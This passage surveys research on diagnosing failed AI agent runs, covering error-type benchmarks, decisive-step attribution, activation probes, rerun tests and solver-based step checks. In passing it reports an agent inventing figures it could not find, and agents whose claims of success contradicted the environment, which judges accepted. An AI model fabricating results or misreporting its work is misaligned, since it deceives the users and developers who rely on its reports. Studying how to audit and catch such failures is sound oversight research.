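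Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, found inconsistencies in the annotations that remained after the checking. In one trace, an agent kept calling a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments. The annotators assigned the same mistake to the tool's span in steps 4 and 5 and to the model's span in steps 6 and 7. In another trace, the agent skipped a planned search and answered from memory, and the annotators gave that one span two labels, one for deviating from the goal and one for not following instructions. An auditor who finds and understands both errors can still lose points for naming the other span or only one of the labels.

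### Scores on TRAIL in 2025 and 2026

In the original tests, each model received a whole trace and the list of error types, and had to report every error with its type and span. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, getting both right for 18% of errors on GAIA and 5% on SWE-bench. The SWE-bench traces were too long for three of the eight models to process.

Two groups have since tested newer models, but they calculate this joint score differently. Madvil and colleagues divide the number of correct findings by the number of errors the auditor reported. Sanayei and colleagues divide it by the number of errors that humans labelled. If a trace has ten labelled errors, and an auditor reports four and gets two right, the joint score is 50% by the first method and 20% by the second.

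| Auditor | Correct findings as a share of | GAIA | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole trace at once | Reported errors | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, span by span | Reported errors | 61.6% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, whole trace at once | Labelled errors | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, as part of Sauron | Labelled errors | 44% | 10% |

Newer models have brought little improvement when they read a whole trace at once, and changing the method has helped more. Madvil and colleagues, of the evaluation company Deepchecks, had GPT-5.4 judge spans separately and added some checks of the whole run, which raised its score on GAIA fourfold. Sauron, which looks up parts of the trace as needed, doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score at about twice the cost.

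The 63.8% and 10% on SWE-bench come from different measures, so they don't show that one system is six times better than the other. The first measure doesn't count the errors an auditor missed, so an auditor that reports a few obvious errors can score very well on the first and badly on the second. A developer who wants to fix everything should care more about the second. On that measure, even Sauron failed to match nine in ten of the labelled errors on SWE-bench, though the inconsistent labels must account for some of those misses.

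Madvil and colleagues also found that models reading a whole trace are better at identifying the kinds of error it contains than at locating them. On SWE-bench, GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 0.50 for error types, but only 7% of the errors it reported were in the right span. Sanayei and colleagues' results show a similar gap on SWE-bench but not on GAIA. Neither group tested a model newer than GPT-5.6 on *TRAIL*.

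### Checking a run against explicit constraints

*AgentRx* (February 2026) adds a stage before the judge reads the trace. A language model writes constraints that a correct run should satisfy. It derives some from the descriptions of the tools and any written policy, and others from the user's request and what the agent has seen so far. Each constraint C has a guard G, which determines whether it applies at step k, and an assertion Φ, which the step either satisfies or violates:

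EVAL(C, k) = skip if G(k) = 0; otherwise Φ(k), together with the evidence.

Ordinary code checks constraints about structured data, such as whether two numbers match, while a language model checks those that require interpretation. In one run, a shopping agent looked up a product and told the customer that there were 11 T-shirt options. The check for this constraint counts the options in the tool's response and compares the total with the agent's number.

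A similar constraint for the calendar run might require the agent to have searched for every kind of event at a given time before it declares that time free. Step 3 would violate this constraint. A useful constraint for step 1 is harder to write. A model could write "the agent must check Ana's calendar too", but that would rest on the model's own guess about what "our" means.

The violations go into a log with their evidence. A judge then reads that log with the trace, picks the step that caused the failure, and names the type of error. It may ignore a violation that the context explains. To choose a type, it answers three or four yes/no questions for each one. These are the questions for four of the nine types, slightly shortened:

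| Type | Questions |
|---|---|
| Misunderstood intent | Does the agent pursue a different goal or break a key constraint? Is the cause a misunderstanding and not missing information? Can a tool error be ruled out as the main cause? |
| Underspecified intent | Did the agent need a specific piece of information, such as a date or an account number? Was it absent from everything the agent had seen? Did the agent fail because it went ahead without it or didn't ask? |
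| Misinterpreted tool output | Had the agent received output relevant to its decision? Did it draw a conclusion from that output? Does the conclusion contradict the output, omit something crucial or contain a clear error of logic or arithmetic? |
| Departure from instructions or plan | Was the agent pursuing the right goal? Did it have all the information it needed? Did it skip, reorder or add an action against the instructions? |

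The difference between misunderstood and underspecified intent is whether the agent already had the information it needed. If "our" clearly includes Ana, the calendar agent misunderstood the request, but if the word is ambiguous, the request was underspecified and the agent should have asked. Reasonable judges could disagree about which error occurred, but the distinction matters because a developer might respond to a misunderstanding by changing the model and to an underspecified request by making the agent ask more questions.

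### What the annotators found in 170 failed runs

The *AgentRx* dataset now has 170 failed runs, up from 115 in its first version. They come from a simulated shop, a Microsoft system that diagnoses recurring cloud incidents, a multi-agent system for web and file tasks, and nine task areas in two earlier collections. Annotators marked all the errors they found in each run and then chose the earliest one from which the agent never recovered. The 44 web and file runs had 295 errors, or almost seven per run. The 39 shop runs had 52, and the 42 cloud runs had 55.

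The table shows how often four types were the cause of the failure.

| Cause of failure | Shop | Cloud incidents | Web and files | Earlier collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted tool output | 20.5% | 33.3% | 34.1% | 33.3% |
| Departure from instructions or plan | 20.5% | 23.8% | 18.2% | 33.3% |
| Underspecified intent | 33.3% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Misunderstood intent | 15.4% | 0% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

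Misunderstood intent caused 13 of the 170 failures (8%), and underspecified intent caused 21 (12%). These figures are the closest this literature comes to separate rates for the two, but they depend heavily on the mix of tasks, since all the underspecified requests come from the shop and the cloud incidents.

The label for misunderstood intent also overlaps with logic errors. The paper defines it as misinterpreting the user's goal or constraints, but elsewhere describes it as forming the wrong plan from the correct intent, which fits a logic error. In one web run with 22 labelled errors, the annotators used this label repeatedly because the lead agent kept trying to get information by email, which they considered a poor strategy. An agent can choose a poor strategy for a goal it has understood, so the 8% probably includes some bad plans.

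Three of the annotators independently labelled 30 runs and still agreed closely, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.89. They seem to be the people who developed the categories, so newcomers with only the written definitions would probably agree less often. Each run took an annotator 20 to 24 minutes, and the whole dataset took 62.5 hours.

With GPT-5 as the judge, the constraints and checklist raised its accuracy at naming the right type from 31% to 47% on the shop runs, from 59% to 66% on the cloud incidents, from 36% to 46% on web and file tasks, and from 47% to 59% on the earlier collections. It also got better at locating the step that caused the failure. These figures somewhat overstate the gains, because they come from the best of several versions of the method for each group. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the violation log helped on the shop and cloud runs but made little difference elsewhere.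 One version of the method cost $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

The breakdown for the shop runs shows what the constraints can and can't reveal:

| Type | Correct with the checklist alone | Correct with the violation log added |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted tool output | 66.7% | 100% |
| Misunderstood intent | 5.6% | 61.1% |
| Departure from instructions or plan | 75.0% | 66.7% |
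| Underspecified intent | 0% | 0% |

The violation log made a large difference for misunderstood intent, though there were only six such runs, each judged three times. For underspecified intent, the most common cause of failure in the shop, the judge was never right in 39 attempts. The method builds its constraints from tools, policies and the trace, and none of these lists what the customer left out. A judge may also be less likely to identify missing information as the cause when the agent has given what looks like an answer.

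### Summarising behaviour before diagnosing it

*Diagnosing with Insights* (September 2026) rewrites the trace before looking for errors. Its system, AgentScope, turns the log into a graph of steps, with links that show how one step depends on another. Each step i becomes

vᵢ = ⟨idᵢ, rᵢ, cᵢ, Iᵢ⟩, with Iᵢ = (Cᵢ, Rᵢ, Sᵢ),

where r is the agent's role, c the original content and I a structured summary. The summary has three parts: the step's goal and instructions (C), its reasoning, actions and results (R), and signals such as the agent's confidence or its intention to stop (S).

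AgentScope then runs separate checks for ten types of error. One compares an action with the purpose of the step before it. Another looks for ambiguous requests that the agent acted on without asking for clarification. Each check receives only the steps and context it needs. The system keeps all the candidate errors until the end, when a model chooses the one that best explains the failure.

The researchers tested AgentScope on AgentErrata, a set of 303 originally successful runs into which they injected errors. With GPT-5.1, AgentScope identified the right error type in 45.9% of runs. The same model reading the raw log did so in 18.2%, even though its prompt also described the error types. With GPT-4o, the figures were 43.6% for AgentScope and 20.6% for the raw log.

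Some of this advantage comes from the test, because the injected errors belong to the same ten types that AgentScope checks for. The scoring also accepts an answer if any of the types an auditor names is correct, which favours a system that names several. On Who&When, a set of failed runs in which people labelled the responsible step, using AgentScope beat reading the raw log when the model was GPT-4o, but not when it was GPT-5.1. In the 126 of 184 runs that came from automatically generated agent teams, GPT-5.1 found the labelled step 25.4% of the time, whether it used AgentScope or read the raw log in order. The researchers attribute this partly to the labels, which mark the first mistake, while AgentScope looks for the most consequential one.

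A summary may therefore help a weaker model more than a stronger one, though two models are too few to establish that. A summary also takes time to produce. In a sample of 20 traces, the analysis took from 25 seconds for a four-step run to about 12 minutes for a 120-step run that required 242 model calls.

Summaries can hide errors too. If the summary of step 1 in the calendar run repeated the agent's misreading and gave the step's purpose as "find the user's next free afternoon", the action would look consistent with its purpose in every later check. An auditor looking for misread intent should therefore keep the original request next to the summary.

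### How judges go wrong

LLM judges often treat their own standards as the user's, as Tang and colleagues' model did in its first pass. Sauron tends to be too strict in a similar way. Sanayei and colleagues examined all 65 cases in which Sauron disagreed with human labels on 2,586 criteria for a personal assistant's work. In 48 of them, Sauron had read the criterion more strictly than the annotators did. It often failed a run over the literal wording or a single clause when people thought the agent had done what the criterion required. Only three of the disagreements were about what the evidence showed.

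The instructions may encourage this. The prompt for *TRAIL* tells the judge to find all the errors, although it also explains how to report a trace that has none. A vague category can have the same effect. The judge in *AgentRx* used "departure from instructions or plan" as a catch-all when it didn't have the violation log, which is why its accuracy on that type fell slightly once it had better evidence for the other types.

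Judges also accept things that the log doesn't support, especially an agent's own report of success. Sanayei and colleagues tested this with 637 pairs of runs, each a clean run and a version with an injected fault. A simple judge that saw the full trace caught 84% of the faults and wrongly flagged 13% of the clean runs. Sauron caught 97% and wrongly flagged 2%. But when the agent's claims contradicted the final state of the environment, the simple judge flagged the clean runs far more often than the faulty ones. It couldn't inspect the environment, but a judge with that ability also did worse than chance on these faults. All the runs came from one agent, Claude Opus 4.8, so the rates may differ for other agents.

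An example from Madvil and colleagues shows how a judge can give the right score for a bad reason. An agent had to find two figures in a YouTube video, failed to find them and made them up. The judge gave the final step 2 out of 5, which seems fair, but wrote that the response "correctly represents" the figures and complies fully with the requirements. From the score alone, a developer would think the judge had caught the invention, but after reading the explanation they might conclude that there was nothing to fix.

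Extra evidence can also mislead a judge. In a web run from *AgentRx*, the lead agent wrongly believed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned everything else around the file. Much later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked one of its actions. The evidence given to the judge concentrated on the block, and the judge named that as the cause. The violations in the evidence were real, but they were consequences of the earlier mistake. In a cloud incident, a query failed because of a server problem, but most of the listed violations concerned how the agent had chosen and written the query.

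Long traces are harder to read for errors. The average GAIA trace in *TRAIL* has about 287,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the average SWE-bench trace has 617,000, and the longest has 7.5 million. In the 2025 tests, models located errors less accurately as traces grew longer (correlation −0.38). A year later, Madvil and colleagues still left out 23% to 29% of the SWE-bench traces, depending on the model, because they were too long to read in one piece.

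Other tests of older models support the same conclusion. In *CodeTracer* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 looked for wrong steps in coding runs and had an F1 score of 17.7% on easy runs and 13.2% on hard ones. The hard runs took more than twice as many tokens to analyse. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gave GPT-4o an outline of each step in 143 traces from *TRAIL*, and GPT-4o never named the exact step that was labelled. Always guessing the middle of the trace would have been right for 10% of the GAIA traces.

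Judging one span at a time avoids the length problem but can miss errors that only show across several spans. In the run with the YouTube video, single-span checks caught a malformed tool call that whole-run checks had missed. The single-span checks didn't catch the irrelevant searches or the repeated use of a failing tool, because each call looked acceptable by itself. The judge can miss a misread request in the same way if it doesn't compare each step with what the user wrote.

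## Can an auditor find the step that caused the failure?

A developer can't tell from a full list of a run's errors which one to fix first. The web and file runs in *AgentRx* contained almost seven errors each, and some errors in such runs are only consequences of an earlier one. Failure attribution means naming the step that caused the failure, which researchers call the decisive step. They usually report step accuracy, the share of failed runs in which an auditor names the step that a human labeled as decisive.

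### What makes a step decisive

To test whether a step was decisive, replace it with a correct one, leave everything before it unchanged, and continue the run. If the result is now right, the step was decisive. If several steps pass this test, the earliest one counts. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, put this in a formula. Z(τ) is 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the same run with step t corrected. The decisive step is

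t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }.

Whether a step is decisive depends on what happens after it is corrected. In the calendar run, the agent opened only the user's calendar at step 1, and at step 3 it decided that Friday was free because it had found no client events. Suppose the user is at the dentist on Friday and Ana is on a train. On Monday only the user is free, and on Tuesday both are. If someone corrects step 1, the agent opens both calendars but still looks only for client events, finds none, and moves the meeting to Friday. If someone corrects step 3 instead, the agent notices the dentist's appointment but still has only the user's calendar, so it moves the meeting to Monday, when Ana is away. Neither correction alone makes the run succeed, so the run has no decisive step.

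That conclusion assumes that the agent continues on its own and repeats its other mistake. Liu and colleagues define the test this way in AgentHallu. Zhang and colleagues instead adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness", so correcting step 1 also means correcting step 3, which makes step 1 decisive. Taken literally, their definition could even make a harmless slip at the start of a run decisive, because correcting the slip and everything after it would also produce a success.

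In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. The calendar agent could still have moved the meeting again after step 4, so failure became inevitable only when it reported success and stopped. They also consider each agent's role in a team. If one agent invents a fact and the agent responsible for checking facts lets it through, they blame the checker.

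| Rule | Decisive step in the calendar run |
|---|---|
| Correct one step and any later mistakes (Zhang and colleagues) | Step 1 |
| Correct one step and let the agent continue (Liu and colleagues) | None |
| Find where failure became inevitable (Chen and colleagues) | Step 5 |

An auditor could understand this run perfectly and still get it wrong on a benchmark that uses a different rule.

### Scores on Who&When

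Zhang and colleagues introduced the task in May 2025 with a benchmark called Who&When. The benchmark contains 184 failed runs in which teams of agents tried to answer questions that required web research or other tools. Software assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, which have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs have up to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents.

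Three experts labelled the runs by reading the logs and, where necessary, visiting the websites the agents had used. This took them 84 hours. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those through discussion. When a run contained several mistakes, they looked for the most severe, although the formula specifies the earliest.

The researchers had GPT-4o read the logs in three ways: all at once, one step at a time until it found a mistake, or by repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading one step at a time worked best, but it found the labelled step only 14.2% of the time. That figure is an average across short and long logs, and across tests where GPT-4o did and didn't have the correct answer to the question. When GPT-4o read the short logs all at once, it found the step about 13% of the time, compared with 19% for random guessing.

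Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report these step accuracies:

| Model | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% (32 of 63) | 25.0% (7 of 28) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% (33) | 35.7% (10) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% (27) | 28.6% (8) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% (29) | 39.3% (11) |
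| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% (32) | 35.7% (10) |

The counts are inferred from the percentages, which all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, about half the benchmark. Opus 4.8 therefore got only one more long run right than Opus 5. Even the 95% confidence intervals for the best and worst scores on long runs overlap (24% to 58% and 13% to 43%). These scores are too imprecise to rank the models, though all five clearly beat GPT-4o's 2025 results on short runs.

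In Zheng and colleagues' tests on long runs, every large model found at least 25% of the labelled steps, while the seven small open-weight models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, found between 0% and 11%. These results suggest a wider gap than the paper describes when it says that the large models only modestly outperform much smaller ones.

Scores also vary between studies. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Luna, another version of GPT-5.6. When Luna read one step at a time, it found 32.0% of the labelled steps in short runs and 19.0% in long ones. The model, the prompt or the choice of test runs could explain the difference from Sol and Terra.

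A developer may not need the exact step, because knowing which agent to look at narrows the search. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the long runs. In the 2025 tests, GPT-4o found only a few per cent of the labelled steps when it read long logs all at once, but 43.1% of its answers were within five steps of the label.

### Reading a model's activations

A model that names the wrong step may have no idea where the run went wrong, or it may hold useful information that doesn't reach its answer. Zheng and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with probes. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. For each step, the researchers took the activations x at the step's last token, standardised them, and calculated

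s(x) = w·x + b.

The probe's weights w and b were learned from runs whose decisive step was already labelled. In a new run, the probe picks the step with the highest score.

They also tried "grafting", which changes the model while it writes its answer. Some of a model's attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier text it draws on, tend to focus on the labelled step, while others strongly influence the answer. Grafting takes a vote among the heads that locate the step and pushes the answer towards the step with the most votes.

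| Step accuracy across seven small models | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three prompts for each model | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Grafting | 22–38% | 11–29% |
| Probe | 37–48% | 18–29% |

For the largest of these models, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the probe raised accuracy on short runs from 14.3% to 47.6%, close to what GPT-5.6 achieved with a prompt. The researchers call the difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

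The name is too strong because the probe was trained on labelled runs and the prompted model wasn't. The probe may have picked up the labellers' habits, such as which agents they tend to blame. Grafting also uses labelled runs to choose the attention heads, although it needs no labels for the run it is auditing. A fairer comparison would give the prompted model the same labelled runs as examples.

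*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a control experiment that gives another reason for caution. Its method also scores steps from activations, using patterns learned from other failed runs. When the researchers replaced those patterns with random ones and retuned the method's settings on a few labelled runs, it still found 33% of the labelled steps in short runs and 25% in long ones. The same model found 11% and 16% when prompted to read one step at a time. A method that uses activations can therefore find more of the labelled steps than a prompt does, even when it has learned nothing about what errors look like.

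### Do people agree on the decisive step?

The best model on AgentHallu, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 41.1% of the labelled steps, while human annotators agreed on the step 77.9% of the time before they discussed their differences. They agreed 98.9% of the time on whether the run contained an error.

The gap between 41.1% and 77.9% isn't a fair comparison of models with people. Before the annotators started, Liu and colleagues had four models judge every run and discarded those on which all four agreed. When the judges disagree, at least one must be wrong, so this filter selects runs that models find difficult. Three of the four judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested. If the filter had removed a third of the original runs, and Gemini had judged 90% of those correctly, its accuracy on the unfiltered collection would have been about 57%.

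The human figure may be too high because the annotators were checking existing suggestions written by LLMs. *TRAIL* may have the same problem, since its annotators also checked existing suggestions.

The five proprietary models located 54.9% of reasoning errors on average, but only 11.6% of tool-use errors. Tool-use errors include calls that the agent should have made but didn't, which leave no action in the log for an auditor to point to.

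*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have several defensible causes. One analyst may expect the agents to search the web first and blame the step where they wrote code instead. Another may find that approach acceptable and blame a later step. Both can give good reasons, but a benchmark that accepts only one answer will mark one of them wrong.

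For the MP-Bench benchmark, three experienced AI engineers independently read 289 failed runs from the same two kinds of agent team as in Who&When and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of all the marked steps, 56.1% had a mark from only one engineer, 27.8% from two and 16.2% from all three.

Those figures probably overstate how much experts disagree about the decisive step. An expert who marks six steps and one who marks two will disagree about at least four, even if both would name the same step as the main cause. Chen and colleagues required annotators to choose a single step and report a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement similar to kappa) of 0.64 before discussion. This is far above chance, but the annotators still disagreed about many runs.

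MP-Bench ranks steps by how many experts marked them and compares this ranking with the model's. To produce a ranking, each model reads the run three times, and the steps it names most often come first. The score starts from a sum that gives more credit for placing widely marked steps near the top:

DCG = Σ (2^rᵢ − 1) / log₂(i + 1),

where rᵢ reflects the experts' support for the step in position i. Dividing by the highest possible DCG gives nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on runs by automatically assembled teams and 0.44 on the longer Magentic-One runs, while random rankings scored 0.31 and 0.13.

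In and colleagues conclude that earlier low scores came from the benchmarks rather than the models' lack of ability. Their results support only part of this. The models clearly identify steps that experts also consider harmful, but nDCG gives partial credit for a ranked list, so a score of 0.79 doesn't mean that a model finds the main cause 79% of the time. Most of the models they tested were also newer than GPT-4o, the main model in the original Who&When tests.

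Three different models that each read a run once generally produced a better ranking than one model that read it three times. On the Magentic-One runs, the best combination scored 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the best single model. Results varied more between models than between repeated readings by the same model, so adding a second model is more likely to reveal something new than running the first one again.

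### What the log leaves out

An agent in a team often acts on instructions from another agent. If the log contains only what each agent wrote, an auditor may not be able to tell whether an agent misread a good instruction or followed a bad one. Chen and colleagues examined the 184 runs in Who&When, whose logs leave out most of what the agents received. They found that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures using these logs.

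The TraceElephant benchmark records 220 failed runs in full, including each agent's prompt, the history it could see and the tool results it received. The paper's auditor is an agent that looks up parts of the log as needed. It found 30% of the steps labelled as causing the failure with the full log, 19% without the agents' inputs, and 17% when the log also lacked information such as the system's design. The paper describes the 13-point rise from 17% to 30% as a 76% improvement, which is correct in relative terms.

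The auditor also had the correct answer to each task, which the auditor of a real run usually lacks. Without it, the auditor's accuracy with the full log was 26%. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

### Why later steps look guiltier

Auditors find late mistakes much more easily than early ones, at least in Magentic-One. Chen and colleagues divided its runs into thirds and found that auditors correctly identified the decisive step 8% of the time when it fell in the first third, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Early mistakes are often bad plans or wrong assumptions, which look reasonable until something fails. Most of Magentic-One's decisive mistakes occurred early.

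Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call the underlying problem "downstream contamination". In one run from Who&When, an agent clicked on the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page. It then spent many steps trying to recover, and those steps look worse than the click because they contain the visible failures. In another run, an agent wrote code to loop through search results but didn't handle a search that returned nothing. The code crashed at the next step, and a simple scoring method marked that step as the cause of the failure.

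The researchers' method, called SOAP, gives each step i a basic error score Sᵢ and then adds evidence from the later steps that depend on it. It estimates this dependence from attention: if a model reading step t pays most of its attention to step i, then wᵢₜ is high. The revised score is

S̃ᵢ = Sᵢ + γBᵢ, with Bᵢ = Σ wᵢₜSₜ / Σ wᵢₜ, summed over later steps t.

Suppose a wrong click has a basic score of 3, and two failed attempts to recover from it score 4 and 5. If both attempts depend entirely on the click, the click's B is 4.5. With γ = 0.6, the click's score rises to 3 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 5.7, which is higher than either attempt's score.

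SOAP computes its basic error score from activations. It collects the activations for every step in a set of other failed runs and finds the main directions in which they vary. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so these directions largely describe ordinary behaviour. A new step gets a high score if its activations project only weakly onto a selected group of these directions. The method doesn't need labels for the reference runs, but the researchers used labels from a separate fifth of the data to choose the directions, γ and other settings.

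SOAP, using a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, found 47.6% of the labelled steps in Who&When's short runs and 34.5% in the long ones. The best of six prompting methods with GPT-5 found 49.2% and 25.3%. SOAP took less than a second per run.

The correction for later steps raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on short runs but only from 33.3% to 34.5% on long ones. Based on the explanation for the correction, it should have helped more on long runs, where an early mistake has the most time to spread. With a second model, the best setting on long runs was γ = 0, which switches the correction off. Most of SOAP's success on long runs therefore comes from the basic score, and the researchers haven't shown that attention can be used to trace a distant error to its source.

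Jin and colleagues found that decisive steps also look much like other steps in a model's activations. They measured the separation with a silhouette index, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when two groups overlap. With the best of three standard ways of representing a step, the index was 0.03 for short runs and 0.17 for long ones. This is compatible with the probes' success, because a classifier can find a small, consistent difference between steps that are very similar overall.

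Their system, ReCast, learns to enlarge such differences. It trains on 1,496 failed runs with labelled decisive steps and 1,044 successful runs, which serve as a reference for normal behaviour. Training raised the silhouette index to 0.29 on short runs and 0.59 on long ones. Step accuracy was 45.4% on short runs and 33.3% on long ones, close to SOAP's.

On Who&When Pro, a much larger successor to Who&When, ReCast reached 91.4% after training on part of the same benchmark. GPT-5.6 Luna, which was prompted but not trained on the benchmark, reached 63.6%. A system can therefore learn patterns in the Who&When Pro labels, but a company auditing a new kind of agent would have no labelled runs from that agent to train on. ReCast's scores on the original Who&When, for which it trained on a separate collection, are a better guide to what that company could expect.

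### Testing a diagnosis by rerunning the agent

All these scores measure agreement with human readers, whose labels depend on a guess about what would have happened if the step had been corrected. If the software can restore the run to an earlier point, an auditor can test that guess.

One approach, used by AgentDebug, is to give the agent feedback and let it try again. AgentDebug comes with AgentErrorBench, a set of labelled failures. *ProbeAgent* (2026) lists AgentDebug with *AgentRx* among methods that analyse a finished run to locate errors or guide corrective feedback. As with Sun and colleagues' critiques of plans, the second attempt may succeed because the feedback contained hints rather than because the diagnosis was correct.

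*ReplayRCA* (2026) limits how much help the auditor can give. An agent does office work for a simulated online shop and fails a final check. The auditor sees the run but not the details of the check, and must choose one step and write one replacement action. The software restores the shop's systems to their state just before that step and carries out the replacement, and the same agent continues from there. This test is close to Liu and colleagues' version of the definition. In the calendar run, no choice of step would pass it.

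Replacing an action can also make it contradict the agent's earlier thoughts. Suppose an auditor changes the action at step 1 of the calendar run to "open both calendars" but leaves the thought that "our" means the user's. The agent may then still ignore Ana's calendar because of that thought. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) avoids such contradictions by giving the agent its past actions and their results without its earlier thoughts. However, removing the thoughts may itself change the agent's behaviour, so a success after the replacement could be due to the new action, the missing thoughts, or both.

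A rerun can also succeed by luck. If an agent has a 30% chance of succeeding on any rerun, whatever the auditor changes, and the auditor tries ten different steps once each, the chance that at least one of them looks decisive is 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). A sound test would repeat each rerun and compare it with reruns from the same point without the correction. The evidence for step t is then the difference

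P(success with step t corrected) − P(success with no correction).

So far, reruns have only slightly improved auditors' accuracy in finding the step that caused a failure. When Chen and colleagues let their auditor rerun the system from the steps it suspected, its accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more steps correctly identified in 220 runs. When the auditor didn't have the correct answers to the tasks, its accuracy rose from 26.1% to 27.6%.

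A rerun also depends on a check that reflects what the user wanted. Suppose the person who wrote the check for the calendar task misread "our" the same way the agent did at step 1, so the check tests only whether the user is free at the new time. Correcting step 3 would move the meeting to Monday and pass the check. Step 3 would then appear to be the only cause, and the misreading at step 1 would go unnoticed.

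## Can each step's logic be checked by a solver or a trained verifier?

An auditor who can't rerun an agent can still check whether the conclusion of one of its steps follows from what the agent knew. A logic solver can often determine this once someone has translated the step into logic. A trained verifier scores the step without a translation, which is easier, but the score doesn't prove whether the step is valid.

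### Looking for a countermodel

A step is valid if its conclusion is true in every situation in which its premises are true. To test this, an auditor translates the premises Φ and the conclusion q into logic, then asks a solver whether the premises can be true while the conclusion is false:

Φ ⊨ q if and only if Φ ∪ {¬q} is unsatisfiable.

"Unsatisfiable" means no situation makes all the statements true. A situation that does make them all true is a countermodel, and it shows that the step is invalid.

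At step 3 of the calendar run, the agent knew that Friday held no client events and concluded that Friday afternoon was free. Let F(x) mean that x is an event on Friday afternoon, and C(x) that x is a client event. The solver receives two statements:

- The premise: ¬∃x (F(x) ∧ C(x)). No client event takes place on Friday afternoon.
- The negated conclusion: ∃x F(x). Some event takes place on Friday afternoon.

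Both are true in a world with a single event d, where F(d) is true and C(d) is false. The solver would return d as an unnamed object, but it could be a dentist's appointment, for example. Adding the premise that every Friday event is a client event would make the step valid, but the solver can't check whether that premise is true because that depends on what is in the user's diary.

Step 1 passes the same test. The agent took "our next free afternoon" to mean the user's next free afternoon and concluded that it needed only the user's calendar. That conclusion follows if the reading is right. A solver doesn't catch the misreading because it is one of the premises, and a solver takes premises as given, just as a plan validator takes the goal as given.

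### LogicTrack

*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this test while a model is still reasoning. The model writes each step in three parts: the premises it uses, any background knowledge that links them (such as "a father is a parent"), and the new conclusion. GPT-4o mini translates the parts into SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers, and the solver Z3 looks for a countermodel. If the translation is malformed, GPT-4o mini tries again a limited number of times.

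Each step then receives a score:

score = λ · fidelity + (1 − λ) · verification.

LogicTrack gives each step a verification score of 1 if the conclusion follows from the premises, 0 if the premises imply its opposite, and a fraction α if the solver can't decide. The fidelity score is 1 if the premises come from the original problem, all added background knowledge is acceptable, and the premises don't contradict one another. LogicTrack sends a step that scores below 0.8 back to the model with an explanation of the fault. After two failed attempts, it accepts the best-scoring version, so a finished chain can still contain steps that failed.

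Step 3 of the calendar run would be a borderline case. Its premises prove neither that Friday afternoon is free nor that it's busy, so the step would apparently count as undecided. With λ = 0.5, the system would send it back if α were 0.5 (a score of 0.75) but accept it if α were 0.7 (a score of 0.85). Step 1 would probably pass, because the LLM judge that checks premises is told to flag only direct and unambiguous conflicts with the original problem, and reading "our" as the user's own isn't such a conflict.

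The researchers tested seven fairly small models on eight sets of reasoning questions. The table gives averages without and with LogicTrack.

| Model | Correct answers | Correct answers with every step verified | Steps not verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0% → 81.1% | 19.4% → 27.3% | 62.7% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.7% → 78.5% | 21.5% → 46.6% | 37.3% → 19.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 68.5% → 70.4% | 26.1% → 39.7% | 38.3% → 25.7% |
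| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% → 56.8% | 9.2% → 32.8% | 41.7% → 18.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.6% → 52.8% | 18.4% → 29.8% | 37.9% → 24.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.3% → 70.6% | 16.3% → 35.5% | 47.4% → 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.0% → 75.1% | 23.8% → 41.4% | 42.1% → 26.9% |

The scores in the last two columns improve far more than those in the first, but they are weaker evidence because the checker that decides which steps to send back also produces those scores. The models are therefore partly learning to satisfy the checker. Only the share of correct answers is independent of the checker, and it rose by two points or less for four of the seven models.

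Steps that fail a check are often sound. On ProntoQA, a set of artificial puzzles with rules such as "every zumpus is a yumpus", Gemini gave the right answer 99% of the time without LogicTrack, yet 64% of its steps failed verification. Many of those steps were probably sound but badly formatted or translated. Answers can also get worse when more steps pass. On LogiQA, a reading-comprehension test, the share of GPT-4o mini's steps that failed fell from 46% to 16%, but its accuracy also fell, from 62% to 55%.

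Hu and colleagues tested the score on SARA, a set of questions about tax law, removing one part at a time to see which mattered.

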